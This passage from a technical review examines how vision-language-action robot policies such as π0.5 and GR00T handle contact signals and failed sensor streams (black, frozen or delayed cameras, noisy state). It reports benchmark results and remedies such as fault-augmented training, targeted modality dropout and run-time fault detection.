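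Appending contact to the state worked much better here than appending force did in ForceVLA's tests. The G1's simulated forces were exactly zero without contact, so the policy didn't have to distinguish contact from sensor noise. On a real robot, a contact bit can help it do so. Lei and colleagues more than doubled their policy's successes by using contact only to decide when to give it torque readings.

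### Labelling features by contact events

Contact onset is the easiest event to label. An analyst can mark the moment when wrist force first rises above about 0.5 N and check whether a feature switches on then. Contact often begins as the gripper closes or the hand slows down, so the test also needs cases where either happens without contact.

A regression probe for force level should be scored only during contact. Suppose force is zero for 90% of an episode and, during contact in the other 10%, averages 10 N with a standard deviation of 2 N. A probe that predicts 10 N whenever there is contact and zero otherwise gets an R² of about 0.96 over the whole episode. Within contact its R² is zero, because it predicts the same value whether the force is 8 N or 12 N.

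The same force can also occur at different stages. Parés-Morlans and colleagues recorded a successful plug insertion in which force was near zero during the approach, rose during the search for the holes, fell as the plug entered them and jumped when it was fully seated. A plug jammed against the rim also produced a high force. A feature labelled "high force" could mean "seated" or "jammed", and an analyst would need to compare successful and failed insertions to tell which.

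Slip is harder to label. Gao and colleagues note that a gripper can close without holding the object securely, so gripper width alone is not enough to identify slip. In simulation, an analyst can mark slip when the object moves relative to the closed fingers. On a real robot, this usually requires touch sensors or careful tracking of the object.

A brief event may also be clear in the raw log but faint in the policy's input. The wrist sensor used by Parés-Morlans and colleagues records 400 readings a second, while the policy acts 15 times a second. A 10 N spike that lasts for two readings averages only 0.74 N over a window of 27 readings. An analyst should therefore derive labels from both the raw log and the readings as the policy receives them.

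Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that π0's internal vectors for torque were statistically more similar to those for joint angles than to those for images or language. This may be partly because the torque needed to hold up the arm depends on its pose. Researchers therefore need to check whether a torque feature tracks contact or pose, which they can do by pressing on the hand while keeping the arm still.

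None of these labels is available if nobody logged force or touch. Park and colleagues note that most large real-world datasets lack these sensors and that contact signals can't be recovered afterwards. They could add contact bits to the GR1 data only because it came from a simulator, which can recompute collisions. Images can reveal some contacts, as MolmoBot's backbone shows, but labels made from images will miss contacts the cameras can't see. Such labels also can't capture the level of force, since a rigid finger pressing on a rigid table looks almost the same at 2 N and 20 N.

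## What happens when a sensor stream fails?

A camera can go dark, a video stream can stall and a joint sensor can lose its calibration while the robot is moving. A VLA usually has no separate check on its inputs, so it keeps producing actions. In simulation, losing one camera makes π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 fail most of the time, and a frozen image does more harm than a black one. Random errors in the state have had little effect on most of the VLAs tested, as long as the cameras worked.

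### Kinds of fault

| Fault | In a camera | In the state |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | a black image | zeros, or no reading |
| Frozen | the same image repeated | the same reading repeated |
| Delayed | an image from a moment ago | a reading from a moment ago |
| Noisy | random errors in the pixels | random errors around the true value |
| Offset | a camera knocked out of position | a constant error, such as 2 cm |

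A black image is easy to recognise, because ordinary scenes are never completely black. A frozen or delayed image looks normal but is out of date. If the hand moves at speed v and the image is L seconds old, the hand appears a distance vL behind its true position. At 20 cm per second, a delay of 0.15 seconds causes an error of 3 cm, which disappears once the hand stops. A frozen image keeps getting older, so after two seconds at that speed the error is 40 cm.

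### Black and frozen cameras

Besides hiding objects from one view, Suh and colleagues made whole cameras fail. They again compared versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 trained with and without state (here, the hand's position and orientation and the positions of both fingers). One camera went black or froze at the start of each attempt, while the other kept working. Each score below comes from 450 attempts across three LIBERO suites.

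| Fault | π0.5, with state | π0.5, no state | GR00T, with state | GR00T, no state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 94.4% | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 9.1% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 1.8% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 0.2% | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Wrist-camera faults lowered success more than scene-camera faults, as expected, since both policies rely heavily on the wrist view to find objects. Freezing left success at 9.3% or lower in every case. Each version was trained only once, so the differences between π0.5 and GR00T are less certain than those between faults.

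### Why a frozen image is worse than a black one

A frozen image is correct when the fault begins, so the robot starts normally. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each commanded movement with the direction the same policy chose when its cameras worked. For π0.5 with state and a frozen wrist camera, the typical cosine between the two directions was 1.00 over the first 20 steps but −0.10 by steps 50 to 79. With a black wrist camera, the cosine fell only from 0.99 to 0.74.

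A simplified example shows how a stale image can drive the arm too far. LIBERO's actions are changes in hand position. Suppose the wrist image shows a bowl at distance g₀, and the policy always moves a fraction k of the distance it sees. With a working camera, the distance g shrinks smoothly:

next g = (1 − k)g.

With a frozen camera, the policy keeps responding to the original distance:

next g = g − kg₀.

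If g₀ is 20 cm and k is 0.1, the hand moves 2 cm each step. It reaches the bowl after 10 steps and is 20 cm past it after 20. A black image gives the policy no distance to act on, so it doesn't push the hand in one direction in this way.

Blackout can also slow the robot down. The average size of π0.5's movement commands fell from 0.76 to 0.58 when the scene camera went black, and to 0.71 when it froze. The commands were about the same size whether the wrist camera went black or froze, so slower movement can't explain the difference between those two faults.

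The direction scores only roughly indicate how much a fault reduces success. When the scene camera failed, π0.5's cosine fell to about 0.3 under both faults, but freezing led to far fewer successes. The comparison also matches attempts by step number, so a policy that is merely slower can appear to be going the wrong way.

### Similar success rates can hide different harm

A robot fails the task whether it stops short of a bowl or drives its hand into the table. To tell such failures apart, Suh and colleagues recorded whether contact force stayed above 100 newtons for at least five steps (a quarter of a second) and whether any joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit. The results table covers wrist-camera faults present from the start of 150 attempts on LIBERO-Spatial.

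| Policy | Fault | Success | Sustained high force | Joint too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, with state | black | 21.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, with state | frozen | 0.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| π0.5, no state | black | 0.0% | 2.0% | 21.3% |
| π0.5, no state | frozen | 0.7% | 30.0% | 65.3% |
| GR00T, with state | black | 8.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| GR00T, with state | frozen | 0.0% | 28.0% | 82.0% |
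| GR00T, no state | black | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.0% |
| GR00T, no state | frozen | 0.0% | 33.3% | 90.0% |

GR00T without state gives the cleanest comparison between black and frozen wrist images, because it failed every attempt under both faults, so all the attempts lasted equally long and gave the same opportunity for harm. It applied sustained high force in a third of attempts with a frozen image and in none with a black one. π0.5 with state moved some other object by more than 2 cm in 42.7% of attempts with a frozen wrist image, compared with 5.3% with a black one.

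The real-robot results agree only in part. Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of a WidowX arm putting a block in a bowl, then ran ten trials per condition. With state input, the policy succeeded in all ten trials when the cameras worked, nine when the scene camera was black and five when it was frozen. It failed every trial in which the wrist camera was black or frozen. The difference between nine and five could be due to chance. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the robot touched something it shouldn't have, which the success rate doesn't count.

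Freezing brought the arm closer to its joint limits in simulation, but did not do so consistently on the real arm. One reason may be that the WidowX policy outputs target joint angles rather than changes in hand position, so repeating the same output holds the arm in place instead of moving it further. The robot's controller also limited the size of each step and kept the joints within their range.

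### What the state rescues

State input helps mainly when an image is missing. Across the three simulated suites, it raised success by 17 to 20 percentage points when the scene camera's image was black and by 11 to 12 when the wrist camera's was. When a camera's image was frozen, it raised success by less than 6 points. A policy could in principle use the current hand position to detect that an image is out of date, but it can't learn to do so from ordinary training, which contains no such conflicts.

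State helped more in the WidowX trials. Without it, the policy failed all ten trials with a black scene camera and all ten with a frozen one. When the wrist camera was black, the policy failed every trial even with state, but state made the movement safer. In a typical trial, the arm's closest approach to a joint limit was 0.167 radians with state and 0.007 without it.

Suh and colleagues also introduced faults just after the gripper closed. The table gives success on LIBERO-Spatial.

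| Fault after closing | π0.5, with state | π0.5, no state | GR00T, with state | GR00T, no state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 66.0% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 77.3% | 20.0% | 58.0% | 20.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 69.3% | 42.7% | 26.0% | 9.3% |

Here state also helped when the wrist camera froze, raising π0.5's success by 27 points, but it made almost no difference when the scene camera froze. A held object barely moves in the wrist view, so a frozen wrist image stays roughly correct while the arm carries the object. A frozen scene image soon becomes wrong because it still shows the arm where it grasped the object.

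Policies with state input also dropped objects less often. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts with state and 28.7% without it, while GR00T dropped it in 6.7% and 42.7%. The blackout made both policies switch more often between opening and closing the gripper. The finger positions in the state probably help a policy detect that the gripper is already holding something.

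Without state, a black wrist camera caused clearly more drops than a frozen one, by 22 points for π0.5 and 36 for GR00T. With state, the gaps were only 2 to 3 points and could be chance. Suh and colleagues also report that freezing the scene camera caused more drops than blacking it out, but this claim rests on 8 drops against 3 for π0.5 and 7 against 4 for GR00T. For π0.5 without state, blacking out the scene camera was again worse.

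State input doesn't make every failure safer. With a wrist camera frozen from the start, π0.5 touched other objects or fixtures in 19.5% of steps with state input and 12.6% without it.

### Errors in the state itself

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with random errors in the reported hand pose. The robot's controller still received the true pose, so the arm carried out every command correctly. At the highest noise level, the errors had a standard deviation of 5 cm in position and 8° in orientation.

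| Model | Accurate hand pose | Noisy hand pose |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| π0 | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 77.7% |
| LingBot-VA (receives no state) | 95.0% | 97.2% |

LingBot-VA scored 2.2 points higher with noise added to the state, but the noise can't have caused the gain because the model never receives the state. Changes of about that size in the other models are therefore too small to interpret. NORA and MolmoAct also don't use the state, and their scores didn't change at all.

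π0.5's stability is probably not evidence of robustness either. Cui and colleagues list state among its inputs, but they used the released LIBERO version, which according to Suh and colleagues does not use it. The noise changed π0.5's first action by no more than its own random variation does.

X-VLA was the only model that clearly depended on an accurate hand pose. It outputs absolute hand positions, and Cui and colleagues suggest that it uses the reported pose as the reference point for those positions. Even so, it kept at least 90% of its normal success rate with noise of up to 2 cm.

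On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97% of the time when Cui and colleagues replaced its state input with random or frozen readings, evidently because it located the arm from the images. Success fell to 47% when they added 2 cm of noise to the controller's position estimate, which made the arm move incorrectly, but was 96% when they added the same noise only to the policy's input.

These results are compatible with the benefit that Suh and colleagues found. A policy may hardly use its state while both cameras work but rely on it when an image is missing. However, the two studies used different trained models, and neither corrupted the state and a camera at the same time.

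Very small policies seem to need accurate state even with working cameras. *PredVLA* (2026) presents a policy with fewer than a million parameters that corrects its own predictions using its observations. Replacing a quarter of the state readings used for correction with readings from another episode lowered success by 6 points on LIBERO-Spatial, 4 on Goal and 50 on Object. Doing the same to half of the images changed success by less than 5 points. This is consistent with *Let It Be Simple*, whose small policy collapsed without state.

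A constant offset may do more harm than random noise, because random errors partly cancel from one step to the next while an offset is always in the same direction. Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested changed table heights, which had much the same effect as an offset of 8 to 10 cm in the height reading, and their π0 policy failed every time. In Cui and colleagues' tests, noise lowered π0's score by only 4 points. The two studies also used different tasks and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

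*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison, although it added the errors to π0's actions instead of its state. Random errors of up to 0.04 in each action value cut success from 96.0% to 63.5%, and a constant error of 0.03 cut it to 23.0%. The study covers 17 kinds of disturbance to images, instructions, actions and the environment, but none to the joint readings.

### Training with faults

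The most direct remedy is to include faulty images in the training data. Suh and colleagues blacked out one camera in a share of π0.5's training examples and left the demonstrated actions unchanged. The table covers LIBERO-Spatial, with state as an input.

| Blackout in training | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 22.0% | 2.7% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
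| Scene, 10% of examples | 96.0% | 91.0% | 34.3% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene, 20% of examples | 94.7% | 94.0% | 53.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Wrist, 20% of examples | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 30.0% |
| Either, 10% each | 94.3% | 85.7% | 12.7% | 68.3% | 8.7% |

Training with black scene-camera images almost eliminated the performance loss from that fault, without visibly reducing performance when both cameras worked. The wrist view and the state therefore contain enough information for these tasks, but ordinary training doesn't teach the policy to rely on them alone. The training didn't help when the wrist camera failed.

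Part of the benefit of training with blacked-out images carried over to frozen images, which these policies had not seen in training. Blacking out only the scene camera in 10% of examples raised success with a frozen scene camera to 34.3%, but when the other camera was also blacked out in some examples, with the scene camera still at 10%, success rose to only 12.7%. A policy that loses only the scene camera in training may learn to rely less on it in general. A policy that can lose either camera may instead learn to recognise a black image and switch to the other view, which doesn't help with a frozen image because it looks normal.

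The benefit of wrist-blackout training also varied between policies. For GR00T with state input, this training raised the success rate with a black wrist camera from 8.0% to 93.3%, but the rate with a frozen wrist camera stayed at zero. For π0.5 without state input, it reduced the share of steps with excessive joint speed when the wrist camera froze from 2.9% to 0.4%, but increased the share with unwanted contact from 5.9% to 10.0%.

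Suh and colleagues copied parts of the policy trained with scene-camera blackouts into the ordinary policy to find where in the network the improvement lies. With the scene camera black, the ordinary policy succeeded 22.7% of the time. Copying the vision encoder raised this to 38.0%, copying the action expert to 26.0%, and copying the language backbone to 90.0%, so most of the improvement is in the language backbone.

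The trained policies also attended more to the working camera. But when Suh and colleagues gave the ordinary policy the same overall split of attention between the cameras and the state, success with a black scene camera rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%. Increasing attention to the state reduced success, and the strongest setting reduced it to zero. The policy evidently needs to learn how to use the remaining inputs, not just attend to them more.

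Suh and colleagues tried to prepare the released π0.5 for frozen cameras by training it further on data that included old images. About 6% of the examples had images 8 to 40 frames out of date. Success with a frozen scene camera rose only from 0% to 7.3%, and success with a frozen wrist camera stayed at 0%. A larger share of old images might help more.

For noisy images, Guo and colleagues let an algorithm choose which disturbance to train on. At training step n, it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

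r + α√(log n / m),

where r is how much the disturbance has recently raised the training loss, m is how often the algorithm has chosen it, and α sets how much to favour neglected ones. They also trained the policy to tolerate errors in its own actions. With 10% of pixels set to extreme values, π0's success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. With undisturbed images, it fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%. Choosing the disturbances at random was much less effective, reaching 54.5% on the bad-pixel test.

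### Dropping the dominant input on a real robot

Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tried a more selective method on a two-armed robot. The policy receives three camera images, an instruction and the motor currents, which indicate contact. At each training step, software measures what share of the action expert's attention goes to vision, language and motor currents. It then removes the input with the largest share from up to 60% of the examples in the next step. The training loss also rewards an even split of attention, by subtracting a small multiple of

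H = −Σ pₘ log pₘ,

where pₘ is the share for input m.

The evaluation covered six tasks, including closing a zipper, folding a towel and pulling out a plug, with five attempts at each. In the vision-loss test, all three cameras failed together for a randomly chosen 10% of action chunks.

| Training | Working cameras | Intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
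| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | not tested |

After ordinary training, most attempts failed when images were missing even briefly. At the start of an action chunk generated without images, the commanded joint angles jumped about three times as much as usual, compared with 2.3 times after training with targeted dropout.

The method reduced precision. With working cameras, the ordinary policy closed the zipper in three of five attempts, while the policy with targeted dropout never grasped the tab. Shikada and colleagues suggest that weaker reliance on vision may be the reason, but five attempts are too few to be sure.

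It is also unclear which part of the method matters, because the random version lacked both the reward for even attention and the targeted choice. The reward alone evened out the attention before any dropout began. However, the attention experiments by Suh and colleagues show that evenly spread attention doesn't necessarily mean even reliance. The test also used the same kind of masking as the training, and only for short gaps.

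### Handling faults at run time

Retraining isn't always possible, so Suh and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty camera's tokens with averages. For each token position p, software computes the mean vector over N normal images:

h̄ₚ = (1/N) Σ hₚ(Iᵢ).

When an image is completely black or exactly repeats the previous one, these averages replace its tokens. The policy then receives something like a typical view, with no details of any particular scene. The table is for π0.5 with state.

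| Fault | Original image | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scene black from the start | 22.7% | 64.7% |
| Scene frozen from the start | 6.0% | 68.0% |
| Wrist black from the start | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| Wrist frozen from the start | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Wrist black from the grasp | 76.7% | 50.7% |
| Wrist frozen from the grasp | 68.7% | 47.3% |

Replacing the failed input with an average works well for the scene camera but does harm when the wrist camera fails during a grasp. At that point, the frozen image is still nearly right, while the average mixes views with and without an object in the gripper. The effect also depends on the policy. The same method lowered GR00T's success when the scene camera's image was black.

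Higher success again came with more disturbance when the scene camera was black. π0.5 displaced other objects in 13.3% of attempts with the average tokens, up from 6.7% without them. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image inhibits the robot's movement, while the average tokens resemble valid input closely enough for it to keep moving. But when images were frozen from the start, the average tokens reduced both contact and displacement.

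*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the images agree with the robot's movement. It uses the joint readings to calculate where the gripper should appear in each image, then compares this with where it does appear. It also checks whether the image changes as the arm moves. If the images seem to be late, it shifts them towards the expected gripper position and has the policy generate a new action chunk. Before the robot carries out the chunk, it checks the chunk's direction, size and smoothness.

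π0 was tested on four LIBERO suites, with each fault applied to both cameras at once. The comparison method pauses the robot whenever the images look old or repeated.

| Fault | π0 alone | Pause on old images | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| Pattern covering part of each image | 49.3% | 48.5% | 90.3% |
| Images frozen | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

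With the simple pause, the robot never completed a task with late images, because every image was late and it never resumed. A three-frame delay is evidently mild enough that continuing cautiously works better than stopping. Most of ActFovea's gain with late images came from checking the actions. Without that check, the gain fell from 9.8 points to 2.3.

When both cameras are frozen, ActFovea stops the robot instead of continuing the task. It did so in all 2,000 attempts, after an average of two more small movements. Without this stop, the robot carried out about 259 more actions after the software detected the fault. Yu and colleagues don't guarantee that stopping prevents a collision.

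ActFovea's check depends on accurate joint readings. If a joint encoder were offset, the software would predict the wrong position for the gripper in the image and could flag a working camera as faulty. Yu and colleagues tested faults in the images and actions but not in the state.
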